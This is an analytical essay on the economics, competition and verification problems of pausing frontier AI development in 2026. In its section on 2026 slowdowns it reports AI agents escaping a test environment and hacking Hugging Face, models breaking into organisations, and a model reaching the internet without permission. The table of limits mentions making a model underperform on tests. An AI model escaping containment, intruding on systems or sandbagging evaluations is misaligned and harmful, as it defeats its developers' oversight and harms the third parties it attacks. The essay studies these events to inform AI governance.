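A company's potential loss from its own failed spending is separate from both threat and hazard exposure. Meta is well protected against such a failure. Excluding a large legal settlement, it earned $22.9 billion from operations in the third quarter of 2026, and its capital budget for the year equals about six quarters of earnings at that level. If AI disappointed, Meta's shareholders would lose a great deal of money, but the company would still have its advertising business.

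Even so, the companies' spare cash is shrinking. In the third quarter, Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left after its capital spending, but Meta was $2.1 billion short and Alphabet was $9.1 billion short. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion that quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares.

Anthropic depends far more on its forecasts being right. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit, about a sixth of what it had promised to pay, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). At about $17 billion a quarter, its revenue would roughly cover the compute bills due in the following year, with nothing left for other expenses. It expected to raise another $84.6 billion by selling shares in November. OpenAI forecasts that it will use up $278 billion more cash than it brings in before its income covers its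 spending.

Anthropic can leave some of its contracts. The largest of these, worth up to $120.5 billion, is with SpaceX's AI business, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. Anthropic's main contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not it uses the compute. If Anthropic couldn't pay, other companies would share the loss. Broadcom, which supplies many of Anthropic's chips, could owe about $43 billion under guarantees it has given.

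In the contest models, a company that has irrevocably committed its money can persuade a rival to give up. Anthropic's contracts are only partly that kind of commitment, because Anthropic must pay for the compute but can use it for customers instead of research. It could therefore slow its research without leaving chips idle, if there were enough customer demand.

### Those who did not match

Apple spent about $13 billion on all its capital projects in its 2025 fiscal year, a tenth of Amazon's total. In January 2026 it announced that it would base its next AI models on Google's Gemini. Apple's profits come mostly from selling devices, so it can let other companies pay to develop AI and then buy access to it. But this makes it dependent on Google, which also makes the software for most phones that compete with the iPhone. Apple is better placed than most companies to buy AI from others because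 several developers would like its business, though the choice would look worse if one of them got far enough ahead to charge whatever it wanted.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said that the final training run for V3, a model it released in December 2024, used about $5.6 million of chip time. News that a cheap model could come close to the best American ones helped cut the chip company Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in one day. But as DeepSeek said, the $5.6 million left out salaries, earlier experiments and research. Epoch AI finds that final training runs are a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Comparing one company's final run with another's whole budget therefore makes following the leaders look far cheaper than it is.

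DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was arguing that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, and short leads help that argument. The two estimates also measure different things, since Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones regardless of country.

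A follower saves money partly by waiting. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a company four months behind pays 69 per cent of what the leader paid, and one a year behind pays a third. A developer that is four months behind and spends a tenth as much must also be saving in other ways. It can read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, and skip approaches that failed. It can also train on answers from the leader's system, which is called distillation. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these customers probably include AI developers engaged in distillation.

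Most of these savings depend on the leader publishing its work or selling access to its best system. A leader that kept its newest model for its own use would give followers much less to copy, and a follower that learns only by copying can't overtake the leader. Following at low cost may not be very profitable either. By November 2026, shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had fallen to about a tenth of their peak, according to City News Service.

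When others can follow cheaply, the leader gains less from its spending but may feel more pressure to spend. Epoch AI argues that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving, because others would soon catch up. The leader therefore has to keep spending to stay ahead.

### Is China running the same race?

In the third quarter of 2026 Tencent and Alibaba together spent about $20 billion on capital projects, less than Meta alone. ByteDance is private and publishes no full accounts, but press reports in December 2025 put its planned capital spending for 2026 at about $23 billion. Tencent and Google each put about 40 per cent of revenue into infrastructure, which led City News Service to describe Chinese and American companies as "locked in symmetric capital intensity", but the share was 19 per cent at Alibaba, 49 per cent at Microsoft and 54 per cent at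 Meta.

Low spending may partly reflect limits on what developers can buy. American rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, although LaC News24 notes that they can still use such chips remotely. When supply is tight, a bigger budget may also buy little extra compute. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 per cent in a year, but 聯合新聞網's *阿里Q3賺翻淨利躍增2.1倍…擴大AI建設 自由現金淨流出擴大* (2026) lists higher chip prices among the reasons. Alibaba is designing its own chips and plans more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. OpenAI says it has already secured 10 gigawatts in the United States, though much of that was under contract and not yet running, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

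Some statements by Chinese companies support the view that China is racing for the same goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he is pursuing artificial general intelligence. Wu called it Alibaba's main objective in February 2025 and spoke of superintelligence that September. The Chinese government has aimed since 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes the possibility that China is racing seriously enough to rule out a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

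The Chinese government's plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents among people and businesses by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. The White House's plan, published a month earlier, was called *Winning the Race*. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that Washington still allowed them to have. A government that believed the next two years would decide everything would be unlikely to turn away chips, but one preparing for a race of ten or twenty years might do so to build up its own industry.

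Alibaba's accounts also show that it earns its AI profits by renting out compute. Its cloud division made 8.8 billion yuan in the third quarter, while the division with its AI laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion, according to Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026). These figures don't establish whether Alibaba is seeking superintelligence, because American developers lost money on research for years while openly saying they wanted it.

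The evidence so far suggests that some Chinese companies share American developers' goals, and that their government mainly wants widespread use of AI and a chip supply that nobody else controls. These goals could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American lead would be decisive. Budgets would be a poor warning of that change, because a country that can't buy enough advanced chips will spend less than its rival whether or not it is trying to win.

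## How much can one developer slow down alone?

A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety work and still be ahead when it finishes. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. If A stops all capability research for four months while B continues at its usual pace, A still leads by two months. If A works at half speed for those four months, its lead shrinks to four months.

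Acting alone, A can delay the frontier by six months at most. By then B has caught up, and the frontier advances at B's pace however long A waits. A follower that slows down alone doesn't delay the frontier at all, although it avoids building a dangerous system of its own.

A also has to know how large its lead is. If B has an unreleased system that puts it only three months behind, a four-month pause puts A one month behind. If a thief copies A's weights and passes them to B, A loses its lead immediately. B may also speed up by hiring A's staff or learning from A's products. If A is cautious, it would therefore pause for less time than its estimated lead.

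The size of a developer's lead also depends on which rival it is measured against. Suppose A is three months ahead of B, another American company, and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. A can wait three months before B overtakes it. The United States could wait nine months before China overtakes it, but A can use the other six only if B slows down as well. The real gaps are roughly this size by Amodei's estimates.

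### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies make their restraint depend on what other developers do:

| Policy | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | It no longer promises to pause if its safeguards are inadequate |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own requirements |
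| OpenAI, charter (2018) | A safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to AGI first | OpenAI promises to stop competing and help it |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind may not adopt them either |

Anthropic's clause follows the idea that a developer can use its lead to slow down, which a company without a lead can't do. But American developers are only a few months apart, so if they all had this clause, each could sincerely conclude that its own lead is too small to count, and perhaps none would ever pause.

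OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards only if it confirms what a rival has done, announces the change, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival. If every developer followed that last rule, they couldn't lower their safeguards step by step in response to one another, because each would have to stay more protective than the others. But a single developer without the rule could still lead the rest to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

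Google DeepMind argues that some protections do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. For instance, securing one company's model weights offers little protection if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another company.

OpenAI's charter is the only one of the four under which a rival's success leads to less competition. A typical trigger, according to OpenAI, is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and trustworthy enough, and it is still competing with Anthropic.

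Companies can also rewrite these policies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would require it, before training a model that needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, it had set only broad thresholds for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had already replaced the promise in an October 2024 revision.

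### Who slowed down in 2026?

The main cases of restraint in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| When | Company | What it held back | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | Concern about its hacking ability |
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its AI agents had hacked another company during a test |
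| Summer | Anthropic | Some riskier training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A model had got onto the internet without permission |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model until at least January, and general release of some new models | No incident, according to Amodei |

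Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Few of the other delays came with any public estimate of how far they set the developer back.

OpenAI's summer pause followed an attack in July, when its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At first OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on the models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued. The pause has ended, but OpenAI estimates that watching its models for dangerous behaviour now adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run them.

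Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI in pausing. It said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed temporary slowdowns of its own. These are poor evidence that it was matching OpenAI, because its models had also broken into other organisations' systems. As with countries' arms budgets, two companies may make similar changes because they face similar problems, not because one is responding to the other.

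OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September. It acknowledges in *People must remain in control of the future* that stopping put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it acted without knowing what standards its rivals were using. Google did not follow. It announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, two days after news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site that is not an ideal source. Meta, however, delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

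Developers have found it easier to agree in principle on slowing down. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

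In his first essay, on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

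Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But a rival gives up far less by copying an evaluator programme than by copying a long delay, so success in spreading such programmes is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay.

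### Why six weeks may cost only three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait does not apply to safety research. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend that period.

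The AI Futures Project has estimated how much each measure would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
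| 60 to 90-day wait | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The headline measure therefore has by far the smallest effect. While a developer postpones a training run, its researchers keep improving their methods, so the model arrives six weeks late but better than it would have been. The developer mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. If they work 7 per cent slower without it, they lose 7 per cent of 42 days, or about three days.

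Waiting before using each new model in research has more effect because it slows the research itself. Suppose AI does so much of the work that going without the newest model slows progress by a third. A 14-day wait then delays research by nearly five days, and repeating it for six models in a row delays research by four weeks. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, while Lifland's come from a much more detailed model.

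Lifland's estimates for the waits are probably on the high side for what a company would do in practice. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that Anthropic keeps it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research. For the longer wait, he assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He stresses that the uncertainty is wide, and he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

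Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers' leads over one another are short. His description would be hard to dispute if Anthropic had stopped all its research. METR, a nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would now give up about as much of that progress as a twelve-week stop would have a year earlier.

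But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that this will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. His claim is easier to defend if it is about sales, because Anthropic's customers may have to wait six weeks longer for a better model, and some could leave for a rival, even if Anthropic's research has barely slowed.

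The delay could also make the next model safer without postponing it much. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. AI Futures' estimate of two to three days covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities, not what those employees achieve.

### Slow down, pause or carry on?

Amodei wants developers to slow down but considers a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". If they stopped, he argues, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes that developers can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

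The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he is so confident or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part, including those in China. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is an argument against pausing alone, and it would be much weaker if everyone paused. His other two reasons would still apply.

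AI Futures thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down until the lead is gone would not provide enough time. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

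With a nine-month lead, the United States could pause for three months of negotiations, see them fail, and still be six months ahead. But the pause might not persuade China that the United States was willing to slow down, because a government that intended to race might also pause briefly, particularly if its developers kept preparing for the next training run. Such a government would be less willing to accept a longer or more thorough pause, so that would be more convincing. It would also use up more of the lead.

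President Trump said in September that the country didn't need a slowdown and that one would endanger the American lead over China, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. The strength of that objection depends on how much progress developers would lose. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, a complete six-week stop would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead. Losing three days of progress would use up less than 2 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg has also implied that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, pointing to Meta's delay of Muse. His position leaves each company to judge its own risks, which works badly if a company ignores the harm it might do to everyone else.

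Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replies in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he adds that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulators honest.

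A company can be sincere about the danger and still gain from a rule. Amodei's waiting period would apply only to frontier models, so it wouldn't burden a small company that builds products on top of them. But a developer that is behind can catch up only by moving faster than the leader, so a speed limit that binds everyone equally would help keep the current leaders, including Anthropic, in front.

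Critics of the July letter also asked why developers wanted Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. One possible reason, as in the stag hunt, is that a company may be willing to hold back only if it knows that its rivals will too. That doesn't excuse a company from taking steps that require little sacrifice.

A more practical complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also decides which projects count as safety research and so are exempt from the 14-day wait. Its October prospectus provides some evidence that the delay is real, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month there and a false statement could bring legal trouble. But in the same document, Anthropic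 presented slower progress to investors as a business risk.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding as it goes along. He also thought companies still weren't using the extra time to set up serious preventive controls.

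### Making the lead longer

A country can lengthen its companies' lead by slowing their foreign rivals, without spending more on capability. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Suppose a Chinese developer needs 12 units of compute to reproduce the best American system. At two units a month, that takes six months. If export controls cut its supply to 1.5 units a month, it takes eight, and the American developer gains two months that it could spend on safety.

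Thezvi notes that Amodei supports three bills that would tighten export controls. The MATCH Act is meant to align allies' limits on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips end up.

One objection is that a developer short of chips has more reason to use them efficiently. If better methods cut the compute it needs from 12 units to nine, it is back to six months. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has publicly rebuked Amodei over export controls, and argues that they cost American companies sales and encourage China to build its own chip industry. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, but China's investment in its own chips suggests that he is at least partly right. The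 controls might therefore lengthen the American lead for a few years but shorten it later.

Export controls may also make an agreement harder. Chinese leaders could see them as an attempt to keep their country permanently behind, which would make an American lead seem more threatening. Amodei wants the United States to maintain its chip controls and cooperate with China on safety at the same time. He may get both, since rivals have often negotiated while competing, but a country that expects to fall further behind under an agreement has less reason to sign one. Export controls also do not change the gaps between American companies, and nothing obliges those companies to use the extra months for safety.

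Protecting model weights helps against both domestic and foreign rivals. If thieves have a 5 per cent chance of stealing a company's weights in any month, they have about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding within six months. Cutting the monthly chance to 1 per cent lowers the six-month chance to about 6 per cent. Better security also reduces the danger from criminals, who could strip out a stolen model's safety training.

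Anthropic gives the security of its model weights as one of the main reasons for its delay. Improving security first makes sense, because nobody can steal a model's weights before the model exists. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. It is also replacing outside software with its own and plans to move more of its research into similarly protected systems.

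Security work may be cheaper than outspending a rival, but OpenAI reports that its own security improvements brought great cost and delay to its frontier research. Even if a developer secures its weights, a rival can still hire its researchers or train models on its product's answers.

Security can also conflict with openness. thezvi observes that developers have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Tighter secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to see that a company has slowed down, so they have less reason to do the same.

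## What would a mutual limit on AI development need to hold?

Two rivals that agree to slow down each need a way to verify that the other has done so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their arms mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove that a state isn't arming may also show its rival how to attack it. In their view, fear of cheating can't explain the rarity by itself, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

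Suppose state B would gain 30 units if it armed in secret and went undetected, but lose 20 if its rival, A, caught it. B will comply only if A has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. But A's inspectors also learn about B's bases and defences, which would help A in a war. Suppose each percentage point of detection adds half a unit to what A would gain by attacking, and peace under the agreement is worth 25 units to A. A then does better to attack once the chance of detection passes 50 per cent, so no level of inspection deters both B from cheating and A from attacking. If inspections revealed only half as much, any level from 60 per cent upwards would work.

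Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it didn't trust Germany. The Washington Naval Treaty avoided the problem by limiting battleships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. These rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but three cases can't establish how often the trade-off alone prevented a deal.

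For AI, the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on what the inspector examines. Rivals can already see a large data centre from space, so counting its chips would give them little help in planning a strike. Checking what the chips are doing is more sensitive, because the same data centre may also be used for intelligence work or for planning cyberattacks. Model weights are the most sensitive, because an inspector can't take a warhead home after examining it but could copy the weights and leave with the whole system.

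Training methods are almost as sensitive, even between parties on good terms. When METR studied how much Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially valuable and might give others a roadmap for going faster, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

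### How long could a pause hold?

A *breakout* is a secret or sudden advance by one party to an agreement. The other party's *response window* is the time it has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long this window would be if two countries paused AI development, and how it would change during the pause.

In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This spread closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so its contribution falls as the gap shrinks.

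In a simplified version, the gap is 100 units. Knowledge from the leader closes about 13 per cent of what remains each month, and the follower's own research closes another 3.4 units. At first the follower gains nearly 17 units a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. Halfway there it gains only 10 a month, and with 10 units to go it gains fewer than five. The general formula is:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

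T is the catch-up time, and δ is the share of the gap that the spread of knowledge closes each month. u is the ratio of knowledge gained this way to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ at 0.132 and u at 3.9, T is 12 months. A follower that had kept pace with the leader through its own research alone would need only six months.

Suppose both countries pause. The gap between their systems stays fixed, so an outsider comparing the systems would see no change. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. After two years, a follower that breaks the agreement has 16 times as much compute as it had when the pause began, which in the model makes its own research four times as fast and lets it catch up in less than six months.

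Whether the countries keep to the pause depends on what each stands to gain. In Gan's example, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Cheating therefore risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent.

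A shorter window leaves less time to detect a breakout, so keeping the chance of detection at 32 per cent takes more monitoring. Each country will give up at most 1.5 for that monitoring, which is its whole gain from cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost for each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
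| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then a breakout could no longer succeed before the pause's scheduled end at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If both countries also did the same verified amount of safety research, cooperation would be worth more to them and could last until month 25.5.

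These dates are illustrative and less precise than their decimal places suggest. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The finding that the window shrinks as compute grows doesn't depend on those choices. An agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips would largely stop the window from shrinking.

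The example also assumes the follower wins once it passes the paused leader. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be first to reach AI that outperforms the best scientists, so a follower that cared only about reaching that point first would have no reason to cheat.

A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for.

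### Would anyone answer a breakout?

Detection deters cheating only if the other side then acts. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. In 2014, for example, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it didn't withdraw until 2019. A delay that long would defeat an agreement with a 12-month window. In Gan's example, if detecting a violation without responding is no better than missing it, the pause can't begin unless the chance of a response is at least about 65 per cent.

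A severe risk from racing makes both sides want an agreement, but it may also discourage them from restarting development if the other side breaks it. This weakens the threat to restart, which is the usual means of enforcement. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower would know it. The leader's threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race safe enough. Cooperation would then be possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

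### Why near-equals need more monitoring

A lead gives the leader time to respond, because a cheating follower must first close the gap. If the follower were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would rely on its own research, which wouldn't slow as it caught up. Gan finds that it would close the gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement couldn't start at the original monitoring cost but could at half that cost, though by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

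If two countries have equal capability, one that breaks the agreement takes the lead immediately. Whether an agreement can work then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no affordable monitoring will deter a country from breaking the agreement. If a decisive lead requires 12 months' worth, cooperation can last about a year.

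American companies' systems are only a few months apart, so the companies would probably need to monitor one another more closely than the United States would need to monitor China, if a company could turn a short lead into a lasting one. If customers switched back as soon as a rival caught up, a company would gain less from breaking the limit to get briefly ahead than a state would if it could use that time to attack.

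### What could an agreement limit?

An agreement could restrict the inputs to AI development, how quickly developers put new systems into use, or what the systems can do. An inspector would measure something different for each.

| Limit | What an inspector would measure | How a party could evade it in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for AI research | Number of chips and how much of their time goes to research | Hide chips, or record research as customer service |
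| Size of training runs | Calculations used to train each model | Split a run into parts, or improve the model afterwards |
| Waiting period | When training ended and which models researchers use | Use an unfinished version, or call capability work safety research |
| Capability threshold | Scores on agreed tests | Make the model underperform, or add abilities after the test |

A limit on research compute covers experiments as well as large training runs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by postponing one run and carrying on with everything else. If the limit were set at 10 per cent of each developer's total compute, and that total doubled every six months, research compute would still quadruple in a year. A fixed amount would prevent that, although better methods would weaken even a fixed limit by getting more out of each chip.

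**Training runs** are easier to define, and a big one occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. But a ceiling on initial training alone would miss later training and the extra time a finished model can spend on each problem, which now provide much of a system's ability.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares his proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Gan simulates a similar rule, which makes researchers use a model from some months earlier. The rule cuts the risk that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent. But if a foreign follower keeps racing, it raises the total risk from 80 to 87 per cent, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.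 This result depends on Gan's assumptions about the follower, but it is a reason to seek the same rule abroad.

A **capability threshold** is the kind of limit closest to what people fear. WPXI reports that Amodei wants the law to stop developers from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved enough. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits. He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before exceeding it, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

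Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, with lower values meaning better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. This logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, which by the same conversion is a choice between about two tokens. He doesn't know which abilities these would be and isn't proposing that range as the limit.

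A limit set as a single number for every developer would need a shared test, because companies train and test on different data and their scores aren't otherwise comparable. Exame adds that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity it had after pretraining. Pachocki therefore wants several measures. These would help with honest differences between companies, but a developer could still deliberately weaken the version it submits, so the inspector would have to know that the tested model was the one in use.

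The limits most directly tied to danger tend to need the most intrusive inspection. An inspector can count chips without access to any model, but has to use a model to test its abilities. Rivals that don't trust each other much might have to start by limiting compute, even though it is only a rough guide to danger.

### How ready are the inspectors?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises what researchers think a halt to AI progress would require. Governments would track chips from the factory, gather them in a few registered data centres, and monitor those centres continuously. They would also watch for new chip factories and inspect existing ones, since tracking old chips helps little if a country can make new ones in secret.

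Chip counts would have to be accurate. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. If the leader had a million chips, a secret programme that used chips equally well would need about 17,000 to match that speed. An inventory with an error of 2 per cent could miss the whole programme. Governments would have to reconstruct years of sales, including smuggled chips, and there is not yet a general system for checking where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require one for American exports.

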